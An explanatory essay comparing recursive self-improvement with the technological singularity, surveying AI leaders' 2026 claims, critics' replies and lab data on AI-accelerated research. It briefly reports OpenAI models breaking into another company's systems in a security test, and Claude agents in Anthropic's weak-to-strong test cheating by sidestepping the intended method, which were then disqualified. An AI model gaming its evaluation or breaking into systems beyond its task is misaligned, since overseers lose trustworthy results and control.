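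Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year and that research inputs have also tripled, which gives a ratio of 1, right on the border. They then try to estimate how strongly research effort is linked to software, whereas the simple model assumes that the two rise in step. For this they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, that gain must also roughly double research effort, a threshold they put at about 15 percent more effort for each point.

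The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. By 2026 Anthropic's staff thought AI had multiplied their output by about four, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The paper calls the staff's estimate very likely too high. It also suggests that the gain per point has been rising, so it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

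Different inputs can reverse the result. The paper lists another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough to pass it. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This calculation therefore can't establish which side of the threshold the companies are on. To settle that, they would need to publish more data, above all how much of their research budget is spent on running AI researchers.

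### The two ideas compared

No similar list of figures would settle whether a singularity had begun, because people would first have to agree on what counts as one.

| | Recursive self-improvement | Technological singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A mechanism: AI systems help to produce better AI systems. | An outcome or era: change becomes too fast or strange for people to foresee or steer. |
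| What people can measure | How much AI research AI does, and how much each gain speeds up the next | Economic growth, the success of forecasts, and changes in how people live, depending on the definition |
| What would refute it | For the weak version, research that goes just as fast without AI. For the accelerating version, gains that come more slowly when staff and chips stay fixed. | For a dated forecast, an ordinary year when the date arrives. Versions without a date or threshold are very hard to refute. |
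| Who acts | AI systems and the companies that build them | Potentially everyone, including governments, businesses, and people who enhance their own minds |

Recursive self-improvement could happen without a singularity if the loop slowed down, as in the 75-year case, or if it accelerated but improved only a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues model the second possibility by separating the skills that help AI to improve algorithms from those that are useful in the wider economy. Only the first set has to feed back into the loop. AI might improve quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly in messier work. Chalmers described this failure of correlation in 2010. The separation may not last, though, since a narrow system could discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would help with everything else.

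Even if recursive self-improvement made AI better at every kind of intellectual work, it might not transform life quickly. Anthropic expects automated researchers to speed up other sciences, but points out that more intelligence can't shorten the wait to see what a drug does over decades of use, or let a country hold an election before its constitution allows one. In that case, there would have been no singularity by some definitions.

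A singularity could also happen without AI that improves AI, for instance if people enhanced their own minds. Chalmers doubts that enhancement would get very far, because biological brains are slow and their structure may limit how well they can think. He expects it to be at best an early stage, before people replace the biological parts or design entirely new systems. The distinction between the two routes depends partly on definitions, since Chalmers counts people with brain implants as artificial systems.

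The other possibility is broad automation. In a 2025 article included in Cunningham's survey, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy, not from automating research. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek similarly argue that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically even if people still did all the research. For example, a stock of machines that doubled every three years would grow by 26 percent a year, even if no machine was better than the one that built it. If total output grew at the same rate, it would pass Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold for a singularity, but Vinge would not have called it one because he thought superhuman intelligence was essential.

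## What do the heads of AI companies mean by these words?

The heads of AI companies rarely define "singularity" when they use it publicly. Gary Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of them had said what they meant, and that as far as he knew, nobody but him had asked. He was nearly right, but Elon Musk did give a loose definition in January 2026. Readers have to infer what the others mean from context, and then work out what would have to be true for their claims to be right.

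### Sam Altman

Altman announced in the first line of *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025, that "the takeoff has started". He then listed things that hadn't changed: robots weren't walking the streets, people still died of disease, and most people didn't talk to AI all day. He didn't define the singularity, but he described how he expected it to feel. People who were amazed that a program could write a beautiful paragraph would very soon wonder when it would write a beautiful novel. Each feat would become routine and then "table stakes", the minimum everyone expects.

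Altman pictures all this as one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But an exponential looks the same from every point, so its shape is no reason to put the event horizon in 2025 rather than 2005. Altman chooses 2025 because "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", by which he means the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's models. His claim holds only if those insights are enough, or nearly enough, to get to superintelligence with more work of a familiar kind. They may not be, and if AI companies stall until somebody makes another discovery of the same size, 2025 will not have been the point of no return.

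Marcus called the essay self-contradictory, which is understandable. Altman writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, then in the next paragraph that they probably will be in "still-very-important" ways. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about love, games and swimming in lakes and the second is about how much intelligence and energy people will have. But together they make his forecast very hard to refute, because it allows for both a familiar 2035 and an unrecognisable one.

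Altman was more exact about self-improvement. Scientists had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he thought the most significant use of that extra productivity was research on AI itself. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that it wasn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. Fortune understood him at the time to mean researchers using AI to build better AI. His claim was true in 2025 if the term covers any feedback at all, which is its weakest meaning. But "larval" implies that the early version will normally grow into the full one, and a tool that makes researchers three times faster might never be able to do the research itself.

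Altman also described two loops that don't depend on AI research. In one, revenue from AI pays for more data centres to run it. In the other, people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods, and those robots then mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. These loops are closer to the broad automation that some economists expect than to Good's intelligence explosion.

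Altman made the podcast remark thirteen months later, in the 25 July 2026 episode of *Relentless*. The host, Ti Morse, had asked what drives the heads of technology companies and how they work differently from ten years ago. According to the long extract in The Indian Express, Altman replied that his work was the most interesting and important thing he could imagine doing. He said that superintelligence had been "a far off dream at best" ten years earlier, and that he and his colleagues were now living in the moment they used to discuss over lunch "in a very not serious way".

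So he was answering a question about motivation, not announcing a result. He used "the singularity" to mean something like the time when OpenAI's staff began to regard superintelligence as a realistic project. We can infer very little from that about whether AI can design its successor or whether anyone can still forecast the future.

Although Altman thinks the event horizon is behind us, he also said on the podcast that no single moment had been the tipping point, and that the curve "can go one way or another". He seems to have meant that superintelligence is certain to arrive but its politics are still undecided. He described the current fight as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", in which people either accept one model as a "machine god", out of real worries about safety and jobs, or put AI in everyone's hands.

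### Elon Musk

Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, posted on X on 4 January 2026 that the singularity had begun. Two days later he repeated the claim on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. According to the news agency LaPresse (2026), he defined the singularity in that interview as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, and said it leads to an age of abundance. Like Altman, he compared it to an event horizon.

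This definition requires that AI already be more intelligent than people and that nobody be able to turn back. Musk supported the claim by saying that AI was growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data. That supports only the part about speed, because a technology can grow exponentially for decades while remaining far below human ability, as computers did for most of the twentieth century.

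At the end of January, Musk applied the word to something much smaller, a new social network called Moltbook. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their owners) posted messages to one another there. Some swapped tips on automating Android phones, and one complained about its human. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reports that BitGo board member Bill Lee wrote "We're in the singularity", and Musk answered "Yeah." The next day, 31 January, Musk called Moltbook "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

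The figure is correct, since humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. But it is irrelevant to whether programs chatting with each other are a turning point. If Musk measures progress towards the singularity by how much of the Sun's output people capture, "very early" could last thousands of years. Moltbook at best loosely resembled one of Vinge's routes, the large network that "wakes up". Swapping messages doesn't by itself improve the underlying models, and Ma notes that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts.

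In March, Musk said that recursive self-improvement is already happening and that people are gradually leaving the loop, according to the summary of a second interview, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026). He also forecast that AI and robotics could multiply economic output by ten in ten years, his most testable claim of the year. That would require growth of about 26 percent a year, which is between Nordhaus's threshold and Davidson's.

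Musk's post of 22 July, "We are in the Singularity", came three days before Altman's podcast. About a week later Musk gave a reason, which Axios quotes: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is true, but it doesn't distinguish 2026 from earlier decades. Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Musk's statements are also not very consistent. In January he described the singularity as an irreversible moment that people had passed, and by the end of that month he described it as a long process that had barely started.

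Commentators disagreed about who was copying whom. Marcus wrote that Altman was "simply aping Elon", and traced Musk's remarks on the subject back to 2017. Six months earlier, the blogger prinz (2026) had written in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* that Musk and others were mindlessly copying Altman's essay.

### Demis Hassabis, Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind day to day, said in May 2026 that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he made the remark at Google's I/O conference on 20 May and also called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal for the singularity. Marcus thought this statement "safer" than the others, which he told readers not to take seriously.

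Hassabis's remark is safer because it is a forecast without a date. Being in the foothills means the singularity hasn't arrived, so AI's present failings don't count against him. But we can't tell from AI's present state whether it is approaching a singularity. The remark is true only if AI keeps advancing, and Hassabis could be wrong about that even if everything he said about current agents was right.

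He acted on his view. On 5 August Google announced that he would hand over the daily running of DeepMind and become Alphabet's chief scientist, with a focus on the future of AGI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left at the same time to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research on machine learning. Axios called the upheaval the clearest institutional evidence yet that the people who build AI see something extraordinary coming. People do not usually change their careers over something they don't mean literally, so the moves are decent evidence that they believe it, though not that they are right.

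Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips that AI companies use. On Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March, he said he believed that AGI had in effect already arrived. Yet The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious AI as speculative and "made up". To hold both views, Huang must either use "AGI" for something fairly modest or reject Chalmers's view that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI within decades. The first seems more likely, because someone who uses "AGI" to mean a system that is useful across a wide range of office work can believe it has arrived without expecting anything very strange to follow.

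Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word "singularity" and, according to Axios, prefers "the AI exponential". In an October 2024 essay, he also replaced "AGI", which he thought carried too much science-fiction baggage, with "powerful AI", which he described as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He used "the Singularity" for a view he rejected, that the world would change within seconds or days once AI began to build on itself. He argued that experiments, factories and laws all take time.

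Amodei uses plainer words than Altman, who said "singularity", but he expects at least as much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that Claude was already speeding up the construction of its successors, and that AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation autonomously. This claim about the mechanism is stronger than anything in Altman's podcast remark, and it includes a rough date.

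"Exponential" also has an exact meaning that "singularity" lacks in public use. Amodei is right only if some measure of AI keeps doubling at regular intervals. People can still argue about which measure to use, and steady doubling in one of them might not change daily life much, but a flattening curve would be evidence against his claim.

He avoids the word "singularity", but in November Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed an extract from his January essay in a package called "Welcome to the Singularity". The extract is about the character that Anthropic tries to give Claude.

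### The replies to Altman

Altman's podcast remark came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. The researchers who disagreed with him gave different reasons because they had different ideas of what a singularity requires.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the singularity to require AI that does AI research. As Shivam relates, Russell told Business Insider that he didn't really believe AI had reached the threshold, and that he didn't think Altman did either. The month before, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity starts when AI takes over the research, then by Altman's own forecast it hasn't started. But Russell may be wrong about what Altman believes, because both of Altman's statements can be true if the singularity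 is gradual, as Altman described it in 2025.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), take two conditions for a singularity from Vinge. The machine has to improve itself repeatedly, and its intelligence has to exceed ours. They argue that current AI meets neither. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, stay the same once training ends, so the models in that week's incident learned nothing from it. To make a model smarter, a company needs another training run, with tens of thousands of chips and new data that people have prepared.

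These arguments count against a model that rewrites itself while it runs, but they don't rule out the loop that AI companies are trying to build, in which models help train their successors. Riemer and Peter accept that models do some of this work, but reply that people start every such loop. They are also stricter than Vinge, who allowed for enhanced human brains.

Riemer and Peter's case against "exceeds" has a different weakness. They say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far outdoes people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, nobody can say whether machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, so by their own definition nobody could establish whether a singularity had begun. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids this problem, because a very long series of contests could show that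 a machine beats everyone at everything without measuring intelligence on a single scale.

Bostrom was less dismissive and saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he said that current AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as a person does in a job. The Week quotes him comparing AI to a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

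This bears on Altman's claim that the least likely part of the work is done. If continual learning needs an insight as hard to find as those behind GPT-4, the event horizon is further ahead than Altman thinks. If engineers can achieve continual learning with known methods, Bostrom's point affects only the timing. Continual learning may also be unnecessary. An AI system that trains a successor from scratch can include its findings in the new training data, which preserves them even though the old model never learned them. But forgetting each day's work would still slow its research.

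"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He is plainly right by Good's or Vinge's account of what matters. Kurzweil's definition supports him less clearly because it depends partly on speed. But it also requires an irreversible change in human life, and Altman's essay began by listing things that hadn't changed.

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would include AI "setting its own goals and intents". Neither Good nor Vinge required AI to have its own goals. Good wanted his ultraintelligent machine to be docile, and a research loop could run for years on a goal that a person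 set at the start. Agrawal may well be right about AI systems, but Altman could accept his point without changing his own claims.

James Barrat agreed with Altman but used a different test, citing the security incident as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". One escape during an exercise is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI was still able to shut the models down. Altman, unlike Barrat, was describing something he expected to be "hugely positive".

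Marcus took the opposite view on control. "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," he wrote, and he blamed greed for the fact that nobody does. Whether this counts as control depends on who "we" are. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If the companies can't agree to stop, the technology is in one sense out of human control, even though engineers can turn off the servers.

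Marcus went through more definitions than anyone else. He pointed out that the age of abundance hasn't come, that people have not merged with computers as Kurzweil expects, and that they can still foresee some of what is coming. Each point is a fair reply to someone who holds that definition. To test Good's version, he used the ten expert-level tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage and found that AI could do no more than two. That is the right kind of test for a machine that is supposed to surpass everyone at everything, but the count dates from the summer of 2026, and new models can make it outdated within months.

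His other evidence was that companies that had boasted of replacing workers with AI were quietly hiring again. This is a good reason to doubt employers' claims about AI, but it is a poor test of a singularity, since a company might rehire because AI is expensive or because it laid off the wrong people. Marcus comes close to Altman in doubting that our descendants will look back on "a single magic moment" as the singularity. Altman had said on the podcast that there was no such moment.

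Altman found some support under a looser definition. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defines the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results. Whether that moment has passed depends on which results are meant, and for many kinds it clearly has. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* that he didn't think AI had got there. His answer, like those of the other experts, depended on the definition he used, and he began his explanation with "By the definition I'm familiar with".

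### "Recursive self-improvement" goes public

During 2026 the term "recursive self-improvement" spread from AI theory into ordinary business language. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Richard Socher named a company Recursive Superintelligence and raised hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Discovery Loop planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. Axios reported all three in August and described them as signs that laboratories and investors were organising around the possibility that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves.

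Company heads and founders have mostly used "recursive self-improvement" more carefully than "singularity". Altman is the clearest example because he used both terms in one essay. He put "larval" in front of "recursive self-improvement" and explained what was still missing, but gave no such explanation for "singularity". Since the same person used both terms in the same essay, the difference probably lies in the terms. "Recursive self-improvement" describes something that happens inside his own company, where colleagues would know if he exaggerated.

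Favaro and Clark were more careful still in Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*. They listed what people still did better than Claude and, as Shivam notes, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Nobody has published a comparable list of what would still be needed for the singularity.

Claims about the consequences are not always as careful. In *Import AI 458*, his newsletter of 26 May, Clark (2026) wrote that people "might soon" build a system that "may be smart enough" to develop its own successor. After hedging twice on whether this will happen, he wrote without hedging that the process "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world". Like Good, Clark goes from the mechanism to the outcome in one sentence, as if the loop could not slow down.

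Other speakers have dropped these qualifications. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which prinz quotes as an imitation of Altman's essay. The phrase could describe a model that rewrites itself or a programmer with a good code assistant. Musk claimed in March that recursive self-improvement was already happening, which is true only if the term covers any feedback, rather than just AI working alone. He also said that people were still in the loop.

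"Recursive self-improvement" is a more precise term than "singularity" only when the speaker specifies which kind is meant, with an adjective such as "larval" or "full." People can easily drop the adjective when they repeat the claim. Even without it, a listener can ask the speaker for figures on the self-improvement loop.

### Podcasts, posts and securities filings

The setting also affects how exact a speaker has to be. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a falsehood that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. To sue over a remark on a podcast, investors would normally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.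 Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. Investors would find it hard to sue over "We're now, like, in the singularity" because a court would first have to decide what it means.

Informal statements can still get a speaker into legal trouble. In 2018 the SEC charged Musk with fraud after he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private at $420 a share, and he settled the case. Unlike his posts about the singularity, that tweet contained a price and a claim the regulator could check.

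When Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in 2026, it published a notice of a few sentences that didn't mention recursive self-improvement. The company said that it now had the option of going public after the SEC's review, that it hadn't set the number of shares or the price, and that the notice was not an offer to sell anything. In its June essay, the company discussed at length how AI might come to build its own successors. Whalesbook, a website for investors, linked the essay to the filing in *Anthropic Flags Recursive AI Risks Amid IPO Filing*, but the draft was still confidential, so outsiders couldn't know what it contained about recursive self-improvement.

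SEC rules limit what a company may put in such an announcement, and the lawyers left out everything else as well, so the short notice isn't evidence that Anthropic believed its essay any less. A full filing may not show what executives think either. Lawyers fill the "risk factors" section of an S-1 with almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. A warning there that AI might improve itself beyond anyone's control would not show that the company expected it to.

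A definite statement about the present would be more informative. If a company reported in a filing what share of its research AI had done that year, and how it had counted, the company would be liable for the claim, and outsiders could compare the figure with the next year's. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI was preparing to go public when Altman gave his interview. Whether its lawyers let him repeat his remark in the prospectus would be a good test of how literally he meant it.

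## What does the evidence show, and how have the forecasts done?

Anthropic reported in its public S-1, filed in October 2026, that Claude had written more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. However, writing code is only part of research. A month before the filing, Anthropic had published a broader estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well they judged who led the work.

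### What more code is worth

In its June essay, Anthropic had reported a smaller rise, with engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what that meant for research. He put the figure into several standard economic models, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. In all of them, coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on his assumption about the code. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, half of the apparent gain disappears.

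Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered without much thought. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their productivity. In a METR trial published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools are far better now, but people are probably no better at judging their effect.

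Timed tests avoid this problem. In Anthropic's regular test of speeding up a training program, Claude's best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach about 4 times. These figures come from notes on the June essay in jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. The task suits AI unusually well because every attempt can be scored by timing the program.

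### Nine copies of Claude

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results of a more open-ended test, the one in which AI agents studied how a weak model can teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. Ideally, the stronger model works out what its teacher is getting at and doesn't copy the mistakes. Anthropic scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

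share recovered = (P − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the strong model's best possible performance, and P is the strong model's performance after the weak one has taught it. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model could get 80 percent, a strong model that gets 75 percent after being taught has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent. Anthropic then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work for five days. Each had its own workspace, a vague hint about where to start, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. They recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

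The contest favored the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112. But the agents cost only $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra time.

A bigger problem is that the agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. Their best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47 percent on coding tasks. The second best did well on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts. It also acknowledged that it had chosen a problem with a single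 clear score, which most research problems lack.

Results from August suggest that better agents find methods that transfer more easily. Anthropic gave Claude ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix in AI models, and Claude's best fixes also worked on tests it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, while human researchers, who had at most eight hours each, closed 20 percent.

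### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these figures measures how quickly Anthropic's models are improving overall. To find out, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

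The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

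Code per engineer rose more than 45-fold while progress roughly doubled. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in timing. Either most of the extra code adds little, or other parts of research now limit progress.

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although it called this very uncertain and thought that other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. On the simplest reading of this estimate, Anthropic without AI's help would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

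There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two warnings from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration across the industry on most measures, but not on one that gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Developers haven't recently trained models for that setting, so the acceleration may be largest on the kinds of task that they do train models for.

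Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other things changed in the same months, including how companies trained their models and how much computing power they used to run them. These changes could speed up progress without any help from AI researchers. But METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain much of what has happened since.

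Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be "commercially sensitive" and could help others go faster (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. That makes its judgement more credible, but readers still have to take the central estimate largely on trust.

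### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, gives less dramatic figures. It reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent at launching one.

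Public tests had suggested that AI could do much longer tasks. METR's best-known chart shows the length of programming task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Lee points out that the tasks in such tests are self-contained and easy to check, whereas in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing or whether it has been done well.

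Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on the wrong evidence. He found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He is right that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. But the success rates still at least roughly doubled in seven months, which is slow only compared with the forecasts. The rates may also understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder work as the agents got better.

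Later that month, OpenAI released a different kind of record. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The text here is OpenAI's own code, and the measure is the average loss:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The text has n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gave the actual first token a probability of p₁, the second p₂, and so on. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. A recent model reached a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent by the same calculation, and at that point began solving open problems in mathematics.

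METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This figure isn't comparable to the doubling at Anthropic. As the blogger Zvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from teaching models to reason, which this measure doesn't capture. After that flat stretch, a return to steady improvement in pretraining would look like a huge acceleration. Zvi also reports worries that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact.

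The record is also weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models, so automation may account for more of any future improvement.

### How much recursive self-improvement is this?

Recursive self-improvement is happening if the term means any use of AI to help make better AI. Both companies use their models throughout their research, and METR's estimate suggests that the effect at Anthropic is large.

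Recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI developing its successors with full autonomy, is not happening yet. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. OpenAI said in its September report on research acceleration that its agents could now do the work of a research "intern" on well-defined tasks. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

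It is harder to say whether the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A pace that doubles within about a year could be the start of such growth or a one-time jump, and the two would look the same so far. Anthropic was also still adding chips, so its figures don't establish that the loop could keep accelerating without more chips. METR found no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

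### Outside the laboratory

Even a large acceleration inside an AI company may not quickly affect people outside it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026. AI assisted with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, which is unusually high for such young companies but less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output.

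One reason for the delay is that the public doesn't have the best models. The acceleration METR measured depends partly on systems that Anthropic was using only internally, and these could speed up the company's research long before a hospital or an accountant could use them. After a release, other businesses still have to find out which of their messy, connected tasks the new model can do reliably, because they can't infer that from a better score on well-specified tasks.

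None of this rules out a sudden change later. If automated research produced systems that could do most office work, the economic effects might come quickly. But the output and employment figures for 2026 alone would give no one reason to suspect that progress at a leading AI company had doubled.

### What the experts expect

For now, judgements about what happens next depend heavily on experts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes on parts of the research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects alone. They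 disagreed about the timing, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and most didn't take part. They found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal contacts. Academics could be more sceptical because they don't see the companies' private results, but company researchers also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress, which could make them less sceptical. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

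Field and colleagues report that even these specialists used "singularity", "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. One researcher at an AI company defended the word "singularity", although people mock it, and said, "I view it as an event horizon." The researcher meant that nobody could picture what would follow a system that improved itself so quickly, which is close to Vinge's use of the image.

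More data may not settle the disagreement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, explains that participants started from different assumptions about how research works, so they could reconcile the same evidence with opposite forecasts. For instance, a sceptic could accept METR's doubling and still expect the next bottleneck to stop it.

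The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind after METR's report. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. One of its members, Eli Lifland, had put the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, at about 2030, but in November 2026 he moved it to 2027. He and his colleagues, whom Zvi quotes, also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

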